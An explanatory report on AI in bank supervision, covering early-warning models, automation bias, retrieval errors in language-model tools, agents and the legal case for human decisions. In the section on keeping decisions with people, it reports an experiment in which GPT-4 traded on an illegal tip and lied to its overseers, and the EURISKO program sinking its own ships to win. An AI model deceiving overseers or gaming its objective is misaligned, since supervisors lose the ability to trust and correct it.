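Review is a formality when the analyst has no time to look at anything except the score. Suppose that an analyst has six hours a day for reviewing alerts, and that a proper first check takes 45 minutes. That is enough to confirm the figures, compare them with earlier quarters and read the last inspection report. (These numbers are invented, and resolving a difficult case could take days.)

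| Alerts per analyst per day | Minutes for each | Share that could get a proper check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 100% |
| 8 | 45 | 100% |
| 24 | 15 | 33% |
| 120 | 3 | 5–7% |

In the calm system of 1,000 banks, four analysts have ten working days after the returns arrive, enough time for 320 proper checks. At the 50% threshold the model raises 346 alerts, slightly more than they can check properly. At 25% it raises 735, which leaves about 20 minutes for each.

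The lower threshold produces alerts for 19.6 weak banks on average, compared with 16.7 at the higher one. But if the analysts check 320 alerts in no particular order, they will reach only 8 or 9 of the weak banks at the lower threshold, compared with about 15 at the higher one. They can avoid this loss by starting with the highest predicted probabilities, but then they never properly check the extra alerts, so lowering the threshold achieves nothing. An authority that lowers its threshold therefore needs more staff, in this case about nine analysts instead of four.

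Reviewers stop paying attention when a system is nearly always right, one expert says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. This is more likely to affect staff who check routine data corrections than those who handle early-warning alerts.

### Designing a better review

One safeguard is for the analyst to grade the bank before seeing the model's score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which forming a view first reduced over-reliance on AI. It doesn't prevent over-reliance completely, since the experts in the tumour study had their own answers and still gave up 38 correct ones. Grading first also stops the model from later learning from its own output.

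If the queue contains only alerts, the analyst already knows what the model predicted, so the authority has to mix in some banks without alerts and not tell the analyst which they are. Writing down a provisional grade might add five minutes a case.

**Sampling banks without alerts** is the only one of these features aimed at errors of omission. Indirect evidence comes from Allegheny County, where screeners handled every call, not only those with high scores, and so could catch the ones the tool had scored too low.

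However, a random sample is a slow way to find banks the model missed. In the calm system, 654 banks have no alert and about three of them are distressed. Checking 50 at random takes around six working days and has a 21% chance of including at least one of the three. Drawing more of the sample from banks just below the threshold should raise that chance. Routine inspections also provide a sample without extra work, as long as the authority does not use the model to decide which banks to skip.

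Gaudeul and colleagues recommend letting users justify their overrides, and Allegheny County required approval for some overrides. Green says researchers still need to evaluate written justification, so there is little direct evidence on whether it works. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias.

If supervisors have to give a written reason only when they override the model, agreeing with it becomes the quickest way to clear the queue. Asking for two sentences whether they agree or disagree removes that incentive and adds perhaps five minutes a case.

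Supervisors can test whether analysts were right to override a model by comparing the alerts they dismissed with a random selection. Suppose the analysts dismiss 300 of the 346 alerts. If they had picked the 300 at random, about 14 of those banks would be in distress a year later. Finding only five in distress would suggest that the analysts could tell good alerts from bad, while finding 14 would suggest that their review added nothing. Dismissed alerts suit this test because supervisors usually take no action on them that would change the outcome.

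The calculation might take a data analyst a few days a year, but the result comes at least a year late and the numbers are small. To get a quicker answer, the authority could give analysts 30 old cases with altered scores and count how many they correct. Using past cases puts no bank at risk. If ten analysts each spent 45 minutes per case, the test would take about 38 working days in total, so the authority may have to use fewer cases.

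With 50 extra banks in the queue, the first three features would add about 17 working days to the 43 the checks already take each quarter. The authority would need six analysts instead of four or five.

A warning that a particular output may be wrong can also help people catch mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Running two early-warning models side by side would give supervisors a similar signal and take no staff time until the two disagreed.

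The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that explained itself. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. This supports using Shapley values mainly to find which figures to check.

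## What judgement is left when language models read the documents?

The early-warning models described so far use numerical data. But much of what supervisors know about a bank's management is in text, such as board minutes, inspection reports and letters, and until recently people had to read all of it. Language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions. They can now process a bank's whole file in minutes.

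Supervisors use language models for five main jobs:

- finding the passages that bear on a question, such as every mention of a bank's funding plan
- summarising long documents
- classifying text, for example sorting inspection findings by type of risk
- drafting letters and reports
- turning a plain question into a database query.

*AI and the Fed* (Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson, 2025) describes a classification tool at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority that searches thousands of transcripts of banks' earnings calls for signs of emerging risk, such as worries about credit quality. The signs it found matched real episodes, including the American bank failures of 2023. But if the model's training text included accounts of those failures, the match is weak evidence that the tool can detect emerging risk.

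Supervisors had used older text-analysis software for years. Prenio, who surveyed authorities for the Bank for International Settlements in 2025, expected generative AI to improve those tools and make them easier for ordinary staff to use.

### Athena and Agora

The ECB has published more about its tools than most authorities have. Athena searches and analyses supervisory documents. Agora is a "data lake", a single store for the data that supervisors hold on banks. Three accounts show how these tools have changed: *From data to decisions* (McCaul, 2024), *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025) and the ECB's annual report on supervision (2026). McCaul and Machado wrote as members of the ECB's Supervisory Board.

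| Account | Athena | Agora |
|---|---|---|
| McCaul, February 2024 | Translated and analysed documents, and combined them with media reports | Users needed some programming, but staff had tried out plain-language queries |
| Machado, October 2025 | Searched millions of pages, summarised them and showed its sources | Plain-English queries were due "soon" |
| ECB, March 2026 | Had been upgraded with large language models | An assistant for data queries was available, though the report does not name Agora |

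Plain-language queries therefore took at least 20 months to go from a trial to general use. In July 2025, three months before Machado promised them, Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson wrote that the ECB already had them.

The ECB does not appear to have published how many people use Athena. Its latest figure, from McCaul, is more than 3,500 users at the ECB and national supervisors, but that covers 14 applications and platforms together. The figure also predates Athena's upgrade, so it doesn't show how many supervisors now use a language model.

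Machado argued that the main benefit, ahead of saving time, was better analysis, because supervisors could draw on far more documents. The speech gives no measurements of either benefit. According to iefimerida.gr's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), a Greek news report from September, the next step is to use AI to compare findings and supervisory measures across banks.

### What an older method could do with letters

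Before language models, researchers usually had to turn a text into numbers before a program could learn from it. In *Sending firm messages*, Bholat, Brookes and colleagues (2017) did this with the confidential letters that the PRA sends to banks and building societies each year as a kind of report card. They used a random forest, the method that Suss and Treitel later applied to financial ratios, to tell groups of letters apart by features of their language.

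The PRA rates how close a bank is to failure on a five-stage scale. In *Open letters*, Bholat and Brookes (2018) compared letters to banks at stages 1 and 2 with letters to banks at stages 3 and 4. They left out stage 5, where the authorities are already dealing with a failed bank. Letters to the banks closer to failure contained much more language about risk. They also reported that supervisors had become more directive, formal and forward-looking since the financial crisis.

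A language model can summarise what a letter asked a bank to do, which the random forest could not, and it needs no list of linguistic features. But it can also invent things that are not in the letter. The random forest did not have this problem, because each feature it used was a measurement that anyone with the letter could repeat.

Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson suggest that language models could help examiners write letters that follow a template and keep a consistent tone. But if supervisors now write more bluntly to a bank in danger, a uniform tone might remove a signal that its board would otherwise notice.

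### Asking for every unresolved liquidity finding

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor asks a tool to list every unresolved liquidity finding at a bank. The file has 40 documents, which contain ten such findings.

In a common design, the software first cuts the documents into passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and does the same with the question. It then picks the 20 passages closest to the question, and the model writes an answer using only those. Here the answer lists nine findings. Eight are real, one is invented, and two of the ten are missing. Four cases show what can happen:

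| What the file contains | In the answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's stress test assumes that no large depositor leaves | Yes | The passage closely matches the question |
| The treasury cannot list within a day the assets it could borrow against | No | The passage never mentions liquidity and ranks 27th |
| The bank has confirmed that it fixed its funding plan, but no supervisor has checked | No | The model treated the finding as resolved |
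| Nothing about when the bank last tested its emergency funding plan | Yes, as "not tested since 2023" | The model made up a typical finding |

The builders of an early-warning model have to choose its target before training, as Suss and Treitel did when they defined distress. A supervisor who questions a language model makes that choice in the wording of the question, and may not notice. The third case, for example, depends on what "unresolved" means. This is a practical problem at the ECB, where banks can now confirm online that they have dealt with a finding, and supervisors can close minor ones faster. A supervisor who wants to know what still threatens the bank should probably count a finding as unresolved until somebody has verified the repair, but one who wants to know which banks are ignoring their deadlines should not wait for verification.

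The retrieved passages play the role of the predictors. The second finding could not affect the answer, however good the model was, because the search did not retrieve it. Retrieving 60 passages instead of 20 would have included it, but would also have brought in more irrelevant text. Telling the model to include doubtful cases involves a similar trade-off, and works much like lowering an early-warning threshold.

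The invented finding is fairly easy to catch. If each item has a link to its source, and checking one takes three minutes, the supervisor can check all nine in 27 minutes and will find that one is unsupported. Machado said the ECB wants the evidence to be "just one click away" for this reason. Even if the supervisor doesn't check, the bank will probably object when it gets a letter about a problem nobody has raised before.

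Neither safeguard helps with the two missing findings. They have no links to click, and a list of eight real findings looks as complete as a list of ten. The supervisor would have to read all 40 documents to find them. At half an hour each, that would take 20 hours, which the tool was supposed to save. The bank may well know about the missing findings but has little reason to mention them.

### Would a database query be safer?

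If supervisors record findings in a database, the tool can translate the question into a query instead of searching the text. The query might select every record where the risk type is "liquidity" and the status is "open". It returns all the matching records and no invented ones, so this method is better for questions that need a complete list.

The query can still miss findings if its conditions are wrong. Somebody may have filed the treasury's problem under operational risk, and the status of the funding plan may be "confirmed by bank". A programmer might spot this by reading the query, but plain-language access is mainly for supervisors who can't program. The tool could help them by restating the conditions in ordinary words and showing how many of the bank's findings each one excluded. If a supervisor saw that the query had left out seven findings marked "confirmed by bank", they would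 know to ask about those.

Both methods also depend on what people wrote. More than 90% of banks under the ECB's supervision use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). Machado warned in a speech that supervisors could end up using AI to assess documents that banks had written with AI, while the real risks stayed hidden. He recommended sampling the raw data, comparing a bank's account with independent indicators, and questioning anything that looks too neat. A board that never challenges its chief executive could now have well-written minutes suggesting that it does, and searching them would not reveal the problem.

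### A test set marked by experts

An early-warning model is tested against what later happened to the banks. The liquidity question has no such later event, so experts have to read the files to establish the right answer. They can then measure what share of the real findings the tool listed (80% in the example) and what share of the listed findings were real (89%).

The tool must detect a very high share of findings before supervisors can trust it to list every one. If it detects each finding 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of producing a complete list of ten. If it detects each one 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 90%.

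Measuring this takes a lot of expert time. Twenty banks with ten findings each would give a test set of 200, and one expert would need about 400 hours to read their files. If the tool found 190 of the 200, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds would be about 91% to 97%. The set should also include some banks with no unresolved findings, to check whether the tool invents them. Because the tool can give different answers to the same question, the authority should ask each one several times.

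If an authority saves those 400 hours by having a second model mark the test set, an expert should at least check a sample of the marks, because models can favour their own output when they grade.

The experts need to be able to do the job without the tool. Machado lists deskilling as a risk, meaning that staff get used to accepting AI output and eventually lose the ability to challenge it. An authority whose staff had lost that ability could no longer mark its own test set.

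There is little published testing of this kind on supervisory documents. The closest, *Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, 2026), tests a procedure that compares a bank's prospectus with the capital rules and ranks possible differences for a supervisor to consider. The prospectuses were for Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which have no repayment date and are meant to absorb losses when a bank is in trouble. When Credit Suisse in Switzerland and Yes Bank in India ran into difficulties, the authorities wrote off their AT1 bonds, and investors went to court.

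The researchers tried the procedure on documents from both banks, and it found differences between the rules and the prospectuses that later mattered in the disputes. They removed the banks' names, presumably so that the model could not rely on what it had learned about the cases in training. According to their *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, they ran the procedure five times. They also used counterfactual tests, which change the input to see whether the finding changes. They used the same structured instruction for these two cases as for the large European banks they studied afterwards, which is good practice because it keeps researchers from adjusting the wording to each bank.

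This is encouraging, but two cases that had already ended in disputes cannot show how often the procedure would miss a difference that nobody had yet noticed. Even with the names removed, a model might have recognised a famous contract from its wording.

In *The clause that only comes into play when things go wrong*, the practitioner van Wiggen (2026) similarly recalls that language models "missed important details" in long financial disclosures a few years ago. The models have since improved and sometimes turn up useful points, which van Wiggen then looks into further. Van Wiggen could presumably notice the early omissions only by knowing the documents well.

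Language models may be particularly weak at reading charts. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, who had language models update official reports by extracting data from the graphs, searching for newer figures and redrawing the charts. In tests on United Nations reports about GDP, this took 80–90% less time than updating them by hand and produced fewer errors, but the system struggled with infographics and with charts that lacked clear labels. Board papers often contain both, so a supervisor's test set should include some.

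### How much of the work could change?

Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson estimated how much of the Federal Reserve's work generative AI could affect. They matched the Fed's occupations, taken from public employment records, with a standard American database of the tasks in each occupation. A language model then rated 7,820 tasks by whether a tool based on such a model could at least halve the time needed without reducing quality.

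| Could it halve the time? | Score | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 5,290 | 67.6% |
| Only with additional software | 0.5 | 1,197 | 15.3% |
| Yes, if it can also handle images | 0.75 | 14 | 0.2% |
| Yes | 1 | 1,319 | 16.9% |

They used these scores to calculate each of the 12 Reserve Banks' average exposure, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.55, and multiplied it by staff hours to get "AI-augmentable hours". Others, such as mhsu2112 in *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, have taken this to mean that AI could help with about half of the Fed's work.

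That reading is probably too high. The scores in the table average only 0.25. The published scores for occupations use a different scale, on which the most exposed occupation, data warehousing specialist, scores 1. An average of 0.53 on that scale seems to mean about half as exposed as a data warehousing specialist, which is not the same as half of all working hours. Even a task with the top score might take half the time it does now.

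Supervision accounted for 29.5% of the Reserve Banks' budgeted expenses in 2024, or an estimated 6,263 full-time staff, but Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson did not calculate a separate score for it. Instead, they suggested what AI could do at each stage of an examination. During planning, it could combine financial ratios with examiners' notes to recommend when to inspect a bank and how many people to assign. During the examination, it could scan minutes and other documents for gaps in governance or controls. Afterwards, it could help draft the letters. These suggestions are plausible but untested. mhsu2112 used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate individual supervisory tasks. Those ratings are more specific, but they are still a model's output about what models can do.

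In the study, the researchers told the model to give a score of 0 to any task that involved collecting inputs for a final decision, and to anything the law requires a person to do. Because the scores for decisions follow from these instructions, the study does not show that decisions are safe from automation or that a program would make them badly.

The same instructions show how much depends on wording. They list "provide counsel on issues" as a task that a model could speed up with additional software, yet the model gave economists' task of providing advice and consultation a 0. The paragraph defining the image category also gives the code for such tasks as E3, which meant direct exposure, instead of E2. This looks like a mistake left over from renumbering the categories, and it may be one reason only 14 tasks ended up in the image category. It probably made little difference to the averages.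 But a supervisor's question about liquidity findings could contain a similar mistake, and most such questions will get much less scrutiny than a published paper.

### Agents, and where a person approves

So far the supervisor has asked a question and read the answer, but an agent can carry out a series of steps by itself. For the same bank, it might identify the open findings, look up their deadlines, retrieve the latest liquidity figures, draft a letter and send it. If each of these five steps goes right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all five will go right only 86% of the time.

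There is still little public evidence of agents doing prudential work like this. Chiu and Prenio describe the clearest case of an agent in use. It handles regulatory applications and can approve some without passing them to a supervisor. The ECB's accounts describe assistants that prepare material for people. Heimdall, for example, helps assess whether a bank's proposed directors and senior managers are suitable. It reads the questionnaires banks submit, translates them where necessary and highlights passages for review, but Machado stressed that it "does not decide".

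These assessments made up 48.8% of the 2,549 decisions the ECB took on individual banks in 2025. Heads of work units adopted 1,395 of the 2,549 under delegated powers, and the Governing Council adopted the other 1,154 by not objecting to a draft. A person or committee was responsible for each decision, but the people who gave final approval probably did not read every questionnaire. They rely on the staff who prepared the case, who may in turn rely on the passages Heimdall highlighted.

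When an agent writes to banks, a person needs to approve its list of findings, with the excluded ones attached, before approving the letter. Every step before the letter goes out is easy to undo, but someone who sees only the finished letter may not notice an earlier mistake. If the agent missed two of ten findings at the first step, for example, that person would see a well-written letter about the other eight.

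Some approvals need no signature. The ECB's total for 2025 includes 128 operations, such as opening a branch, that it approved by letting a legal deadline pass without objecting. If an agent sorted such notifications and failed to flag a worrying one, the bank would get its approval without anyone having looked at the case. An authority that used an agent for this would need someone to regularly read a sample of the unflagged notifications before their deadlines.

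## Which decisions should stay with people, and on what grounds?

Nearly all senior supervisors promise that people will keep making the decisions, but they give different reasons. The case for human decisions weakens as machines improve if the reason is that machines are poor at judgement. It weakens much less if the reason is that a bank is entitled to an answer from somebody it can hold responsible.

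### Are machines too weak to judge?

In 2018 Proudman argued for keeping human judgement in supervision because machines could not fully match it. He noted that machines could already recognise some skin cancers better than doctors, which freed doctors to spend more time on treatment. He expected a similar shift in supervision, with judgement keeping its central role "until machines can fully replicate human cognition", which he called a remote possibility.

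*Supervisor-centred automation* (Proudman, 2020) imagines a supervisor in March 2030 whose chief executive asks how exposed two banks are to the market for widgets. Within an hour, the supervisor has pulled both banks' exposures from a shared data store and estimated how a 20% fall in widget prices would affect last night's capital ratios. The supervisor also simulates a run on the banks, reads what their boards thought of the risk, and reports that there is no need to worry. Machines do most of the work in this story, while the person chooses the scenarios and gives the verdict.

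The 2018 forecast has held up poorly. By late 2026 the best AI systems solve research problems in mathematics and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are less reliable on open-ended work where nobody can quickly check the answer, which is common in supervision. There seems to be no published test of whether a current model sets a better strategy for a bank than its supervisors do. Proudman may still be right about complex judgement today, but an authority that relies on this argument has to keep testing it and hand these judgements to a model if the model does better.

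McCaul of the ECB goes further than Proudman, writing that human judgement and expertise "are and always will be key", according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*. The word "always" is justified only if the reason for relying on people would still hold with better models.

One reason to leave decisions with people, according to Machado, is that supervision has "no well-defined target function to be optimised". *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022) illustrates the danger with EURISKO, a 1980s program that beat human players at a naval war game. One of its tactics, which nobody had told it to avoid, was to sink its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. A program instructed only to minimise bank failures could similarly order every bank to stop lending and buy government bonds.

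A modern language model would probably classify this as something nobody wanted, but models can break norms even when they can identify them. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4, now an old model, that insider trading was unacceptable. When they gave it an illegal tip, it traded on it and lied to its overseers about doing so.

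How much lending a country should give up for safer banks is also a political choice, and being more capable would not give a model more right to make it. This is a good reason for people to set the aims, but a weaker one for them to take every decision, since they could set the aims once and let a program apply them.

### Crises that do not resemble the last one

Daníelsson and colleagues object to AI control on different grounds. A typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43, so AI has few examples to learn from, and each crisis differs from the last in important ways.

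In October 1987 share prices fell by about 23% in a day, which cost American investors around $600 billion but did little damage to the real economy. The American subprime mortgage market before 2008 was worth less than $1.2 trillion. Even if half of the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered only half of the money, the loss would have been under $300 billion. Actual losses were much smaller, yet the threat of them caused a crisis across the financial system because it exposed links between firms that nobody had known about. A model that judged danger by the size of past losses would have rated the 1987 crash as the more dangerous of the two.

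Daníelsson and colleagues accept that people do not foresee such crises either, but claim that people respond better to surprises. Unlike a program with fixed objectives, officials can change their objectives when a new factor turns out to matter, reason from theory and history, and consult other institutions.

This warning is about controlling the whole financial system. The same authors think AI suits the supervision of individual banks, where similar events recur, a rulebook sets most of the objectives, and mistakes come to light quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann turned the distinction into six questions about any task:

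- Are there enough data to learn from?
- Do the rules stay fixed, or do the authorities change them as events unfold?
- Are the objectives clear?
- Could one official decide alone, or does the decision need a committee or several institutions?
- Is it clear who is responsible for any damage?
- How bad are the consequences of a mistake?

They rate routine risk management at individual banks as well suited to AI, because data are ample, the rules are stable and the consequences are moderate. They rate handling the failure of a small bank as less suited, because data are limited and the rules change somewhat. Handling the failure of a large bank ranks lowest, because data are rare, the rules can change completely, several authorities must agree and the consequences are severe.

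The available data are "ample" for data checks and retail loans, but not for predicting distress at large banks, which hardly ever fail outright. That task therefore has some of the problems that Daníelsson and colleagues attribute to controlling the whole financial system, even though it concerns one bank at a time.

### A bank that moves its risk out of view

Banks also change their behaviour in response to supervision. Daníelsson and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once an authority uses it for control.

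Suppose an early-warning model treats a high share of property lending as a danger sign. A hypothetical bank has £1,000 million of assets, including £300 million of property loans. The bank does not renew £200 million of these loans when they fall due. An investment fund lends to the same borrowers instead, using £20 million from its investors and £180 million borrowed from the bank.

| | Before | After |
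|---|---|---|
| Property loans on the bank's return | £300m | £100m |
| Loan to the fund | none | £180m |
| Bank's loss if property loans lose 25% of their value | £75m | £55m |

In the second case, the bank loses £25 million on its own property loans. The fund loses £50 million; its investors absorb the first £20 million of that and the bank absorbs the other £30 million. The property lending in the model's data has fallen by two-thirds, but the bank's loss in a slump has fallen by only about a quarter.

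The bank may have lent to the fund simply because it was a good customer, with no intent to deceive. After the next property slump, the training data will include distressed banks that reported little property lending, so the model will give property lending less weight. If the authority adds loans to funds as a predictor, the next bank can finance property in some other way.

Someone who read the fund's loan agreement would see the risk at once, but somebody has to ask for it, and people's record here is poor. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that before 2008 the reported capital of banks that later failed gave no sign of trouble. Supervisors had approved many of the rules and models behind those figures. Banks can also learn to manage examiners, by finding out which topics the lead examiner cares about, tidying those files before a visit and putting their most persuasive managers in the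 room. There is little systematic evidence on how often this works, or on how often banks game supervisors' models, so nobody can say whether examiners or models are easier to fool.

A more convincing difference is that people's mistakes may be less alike. Suppose 50 banks hold the same dangerous new product. If each bank has its own supervisory team, and each team has an independent 20% chance of missing the danger, the teams will miss it at ten banks on average and almost never at every bank. A single model used for all 50 banks, with a 10% chance of missing the danger, would miss it at only five banks on average, but one time in ten it would miss it at every bank. That could be worse for a supervisor worried about a systemic crisis. The teams' advantage shrinks if they think alike, as British supervisors did in the "light touch" years.

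Danielsson and Uthemann say that a bank and its supervisor may buy their AI from the same few companies. If the bank's system recommends something dangerous, the supervisor's system may then fail to flag it. They advise authorities to use different systems from the banks they supervise and to consult several on important questions. This gives some of the variety that separate teams would provide, without requiring a person to make each decision.

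An authority can also make its model harder to game by varying its own responses at random, but Daníelsson and colleagues warn that this could cause legal problems. These problems are easier to avoid when the model only chooses what to inspect. An authority can pick some inspections at random and keep its predictors secret, as tax authorities do with audits, but it cannot raise a bank's capital requirement at random or for a secret reason.

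### Who answers for the decision?

An official who makes a serious mistake can be retrained, dismissed or prosecuted, and a bank can ask a court to make the authority explain itself. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that such accountability is harder to achieve when AI makes the decision. A court can compare the authority's guidelines with how an official applied them, but in an AI system the two may be impossible to separate.

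Under the 2013 regulation that made it a bank supervisor, the ECB must normally let a bank comment before it takes a supervisory decision. It may rely only on objections the bank has had a chance to answer, and it must state its reasons. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to the financial system, it can decide provisionally and hear the bank afterwards.

A bank that disagrees with a supervisory decision has a month to ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to examine it. The board's opinion does not bind the ECB, which must adopt a new decision but may repeat the old one. The bank can also sue in the EU courts. Judges give the ECB some leeway on complex economic questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, complete and sufficient to support its conclusion.

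Under these duties, the ECB can use a model to find a problem, but it has to base its decision on something the bank can contest. Suppose the ECB told a bank that its capital requirement was rising because a random forest had put its chance of distress at 45%. The bank could say little in reply. If the ECB instead gave as its reasons that two customers supplied 30% of the bank's deposits and that the bank's stress test assumed both would stay, the bank could dispute either point.

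None of this requires a person to have found the problem or drafted the letter. Defenders of automation can also use the argument about reasons in their own favour. An official's stated reasons may be a tidy version of a hunch, and nobody can rerun the official's decision with one fact changed, whereas an auditor can rerun a program that way thousands of times. But a program cannot bear the consequences of a decision, so responsibility has to rest with the people who chose to use it and with those who adopted the decision. If an authority does not name both in advance, the blame may fall on whichever analyst clicked "approve", as Green feared.

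### Decisions about individuals

The law is stricter when a decision concerns a person. EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies this rule to national supervisors, and a parallel regulation from 2018 applies it to the ECB. The rule has exceptions, for instance where a law authorises the automated decision and provides safeguards. Rejecting a proposed bank director would clearly have a significant effect, because it blocks the appointment and can damage the candidate's career.

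A decision may count as automated even if a person signs it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was making an automated decision when it calculated a person's probability of repaying, if lenders drew strongly on that score. By analogy, if a tool gave each proposed director a suitability score and assessors almost always followed it, the score could count as the decision. Heimdall, the ECB's tool for these assessments, carries less of this risk because, according to Machado, it does not score anyone.

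The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. A model that estimates whether a bank will fail is not on the high-risk list, and the Act's preamble says systems used under EU law to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. Machado said most of the ECB's uses fall outside the highest risk categories, though each must still pass an internal risk assessment before staff can build even a prototype.

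Tools for assessing directors are harder to classify. The closest entry on the high-risk list covers recruitment, but a supervisor vetting a bank's candidate is not hiring anyone. A tool that only prepares an assessment can also avoid being classed as high-risk unless it profiles people. An authority has some time to settle the question, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October.

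Britain and the United States reach similar results for banks but give individuals less protection from automation:

| | Decisions about a bank | Automated decisions about a person |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Hearing, written reasons, internal review, EU courts | Generally barred if fully automated and significant, with exceptions |
| UK | Warning notice with reasons, time to respond, then the Upper Tribunal | Allowed more widely since a 2025 Act, with a right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention |
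| US | Formal orders: notice, hearing and the courts. Ratings: an appeal within the agency | No general federal right |

American courts can also strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary or capricious" if the agency fails to explain it. So in all three places, supervisors would have to explain a serious measure against a bank whether a person or a program had proposed it.

### What officials promise

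Machado wants human understanding and judgement to be central to any output that materially affects a bank, not merely "in the loop". This is stricter than requiring a final signature, since a person can approve a letter without understanding the analysis behind it. Machado also said the ECB would not hand public-interest judgements to opaque models.

*The Global State of SupTech*, a speech given in June (Amstad, 2026), describes a generative AI tool that FINMA is developing to read a firm's documents before an inspection and flag passages worth a closer look. One model proposes the passages, and a second checks whether the text supports each suggestion. Amstad stressed that the tool never decides or acts on its own, and called this a principle, not a technical detail.

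The second model should remove many invented findings, but it cannot add passages the first did not propose. Because the tool learned from past inspections, it will also tend to flag what FINMA's staff have noticed before. Inspectors will still make every decision, but the tool will influence which passages they read.

The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the use of artificial intelligence in supervision* (2025) found that FINMA had no systematic way of evaluating its AI systems for transparency, reliability or non-discrimination. Most of the systems were still prototypes, and the inspection tool was still one when Amstad spoke eight months later. Without such evaluations, an inspector has little idea how far to trust the tool when it flags a passage, or when it flags nothing in a document.

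Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that an authority can confine AI to advice for long. If a system presents one sensible option and one disastrous one, the official has no real choice. Daníelsson and colleagues describe how staff might see a tool do well at small tasks in good years and give it larger ones, until nobody remembers how to manage without it.

### The case for less discretion

An argument that predates the debate over machines holds that supervisors have too much discretion. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. The 1991 law that set the timetable for inspections also introduced Prompt Corrective Action, which places stricter restrictions on a bank as its capital falls. The table omits some of the capital ratios that the law uses.

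| Bank's condition | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Top-quality capital below 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, or a leverage ratio below 4% | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth, generally no dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Either ratio below 3% | At least one tougher measure, such as a forced share sale or new directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless the regulator and the FDIC agree that something else would work better |

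Even here, a regulator has some discretion. If it finds unsafe practices, it can treat a bank as one category worse than its ratios imply, but it cannot treat the bank as better. This restriction, like the ECB's limits on changing a score, guards mainly against leniency.

These triggers often come too late, and an early-warning model would react sooner. But in the calm banking system described earlier, an automatic trigger based on the model would have stopped dividends at about 17 weak banks and some 329 sound ones. A trigger needs a fact that both the bank and its supervisor can verify, so supervisors would do better to use the model's forecasts to decide which banks to visit.

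With machine-executable rules, a program could check compliance without anyone having to interpret the text. Proudman's 2020 speech described how the PRA was experimenting with such rules. Staff would code the most clear-cut rule first, ask policymakers and supervisors whether the code was acceptable, and move to the next, until they reached a nuance that code could not capture.

The limit on large exposures shows where a program might need to hand a decision to a person. A bank may not normally lend more than 25% of its tier 1 capital to one client. For a bank with £400 million of tier 1 capital, the limit is £100 million, which a program can check instantly. But linked clients count as one if trouble at the first would probably spread to the second. Suppose the bank lends £60 million to a car-parts maker and £60 million to the factory that buys nearly all its parts. Each loan is 15% of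 capital, so the bank breaks the limit only if the two are combined. Deciding whether to combine them requires a judgement about how easily the parts maker could find other customers.

A deeper difficulty, for Proudman, is that code contains only the letter of a rule. Financial firms have often restructured contracts to get round the letter, so regulators sometimes write rules that firms must obey in spirit as well. With rules written as code, a bank could run its plans through the program until one passed. Proudman also worried that large firms would gain an advantage over small ones because they have more technology staff.

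Consistency is another argument for less discretion, and Machado accepts part of it. He expects banks across the euro area to be treated more consistently if supervisors ask the same question of the same data and can trace the output. In the United States, a bank's rating currently depends partly on whether a state or a federal examiner visits. But a single system would repeat its mistakes across all similar banks.

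Speed is the argument for automating decisions that is most likely to gain force. A committee that needs two days to meet would be too late to respond to a run as fast as the one on Silicon Valley Bank. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect future crises to be more intense because AI can respond to shocks so quickly. They also think AI could stabilise the system, depending on its objectives and on how severe the shock is. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when sudden price falls reach levels set in advance. A bank supervisor could similarly prepare emergency measures and specify which facts would activate them. People would still exercise judgement, but they would do so months earlier, when they had time to think.

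### Sorting the decisions

*AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities* (Bains, Conde and colleagues, 2025), published by the International Monetary Fund, provides a toolkit for authorities starting AI projects. It borrows a checklist called D.A.T.A., for data, autonomy, technology and accountability. An authority scores one point for each "yes" to four questions: Does it have valuable and rare data? Can its employees use the data to create solutions? Can its technology deliver them? Does the result comply with law and ethics? A score of four suggests that the project is likely to succeed, and a score of two suggests that it is not.

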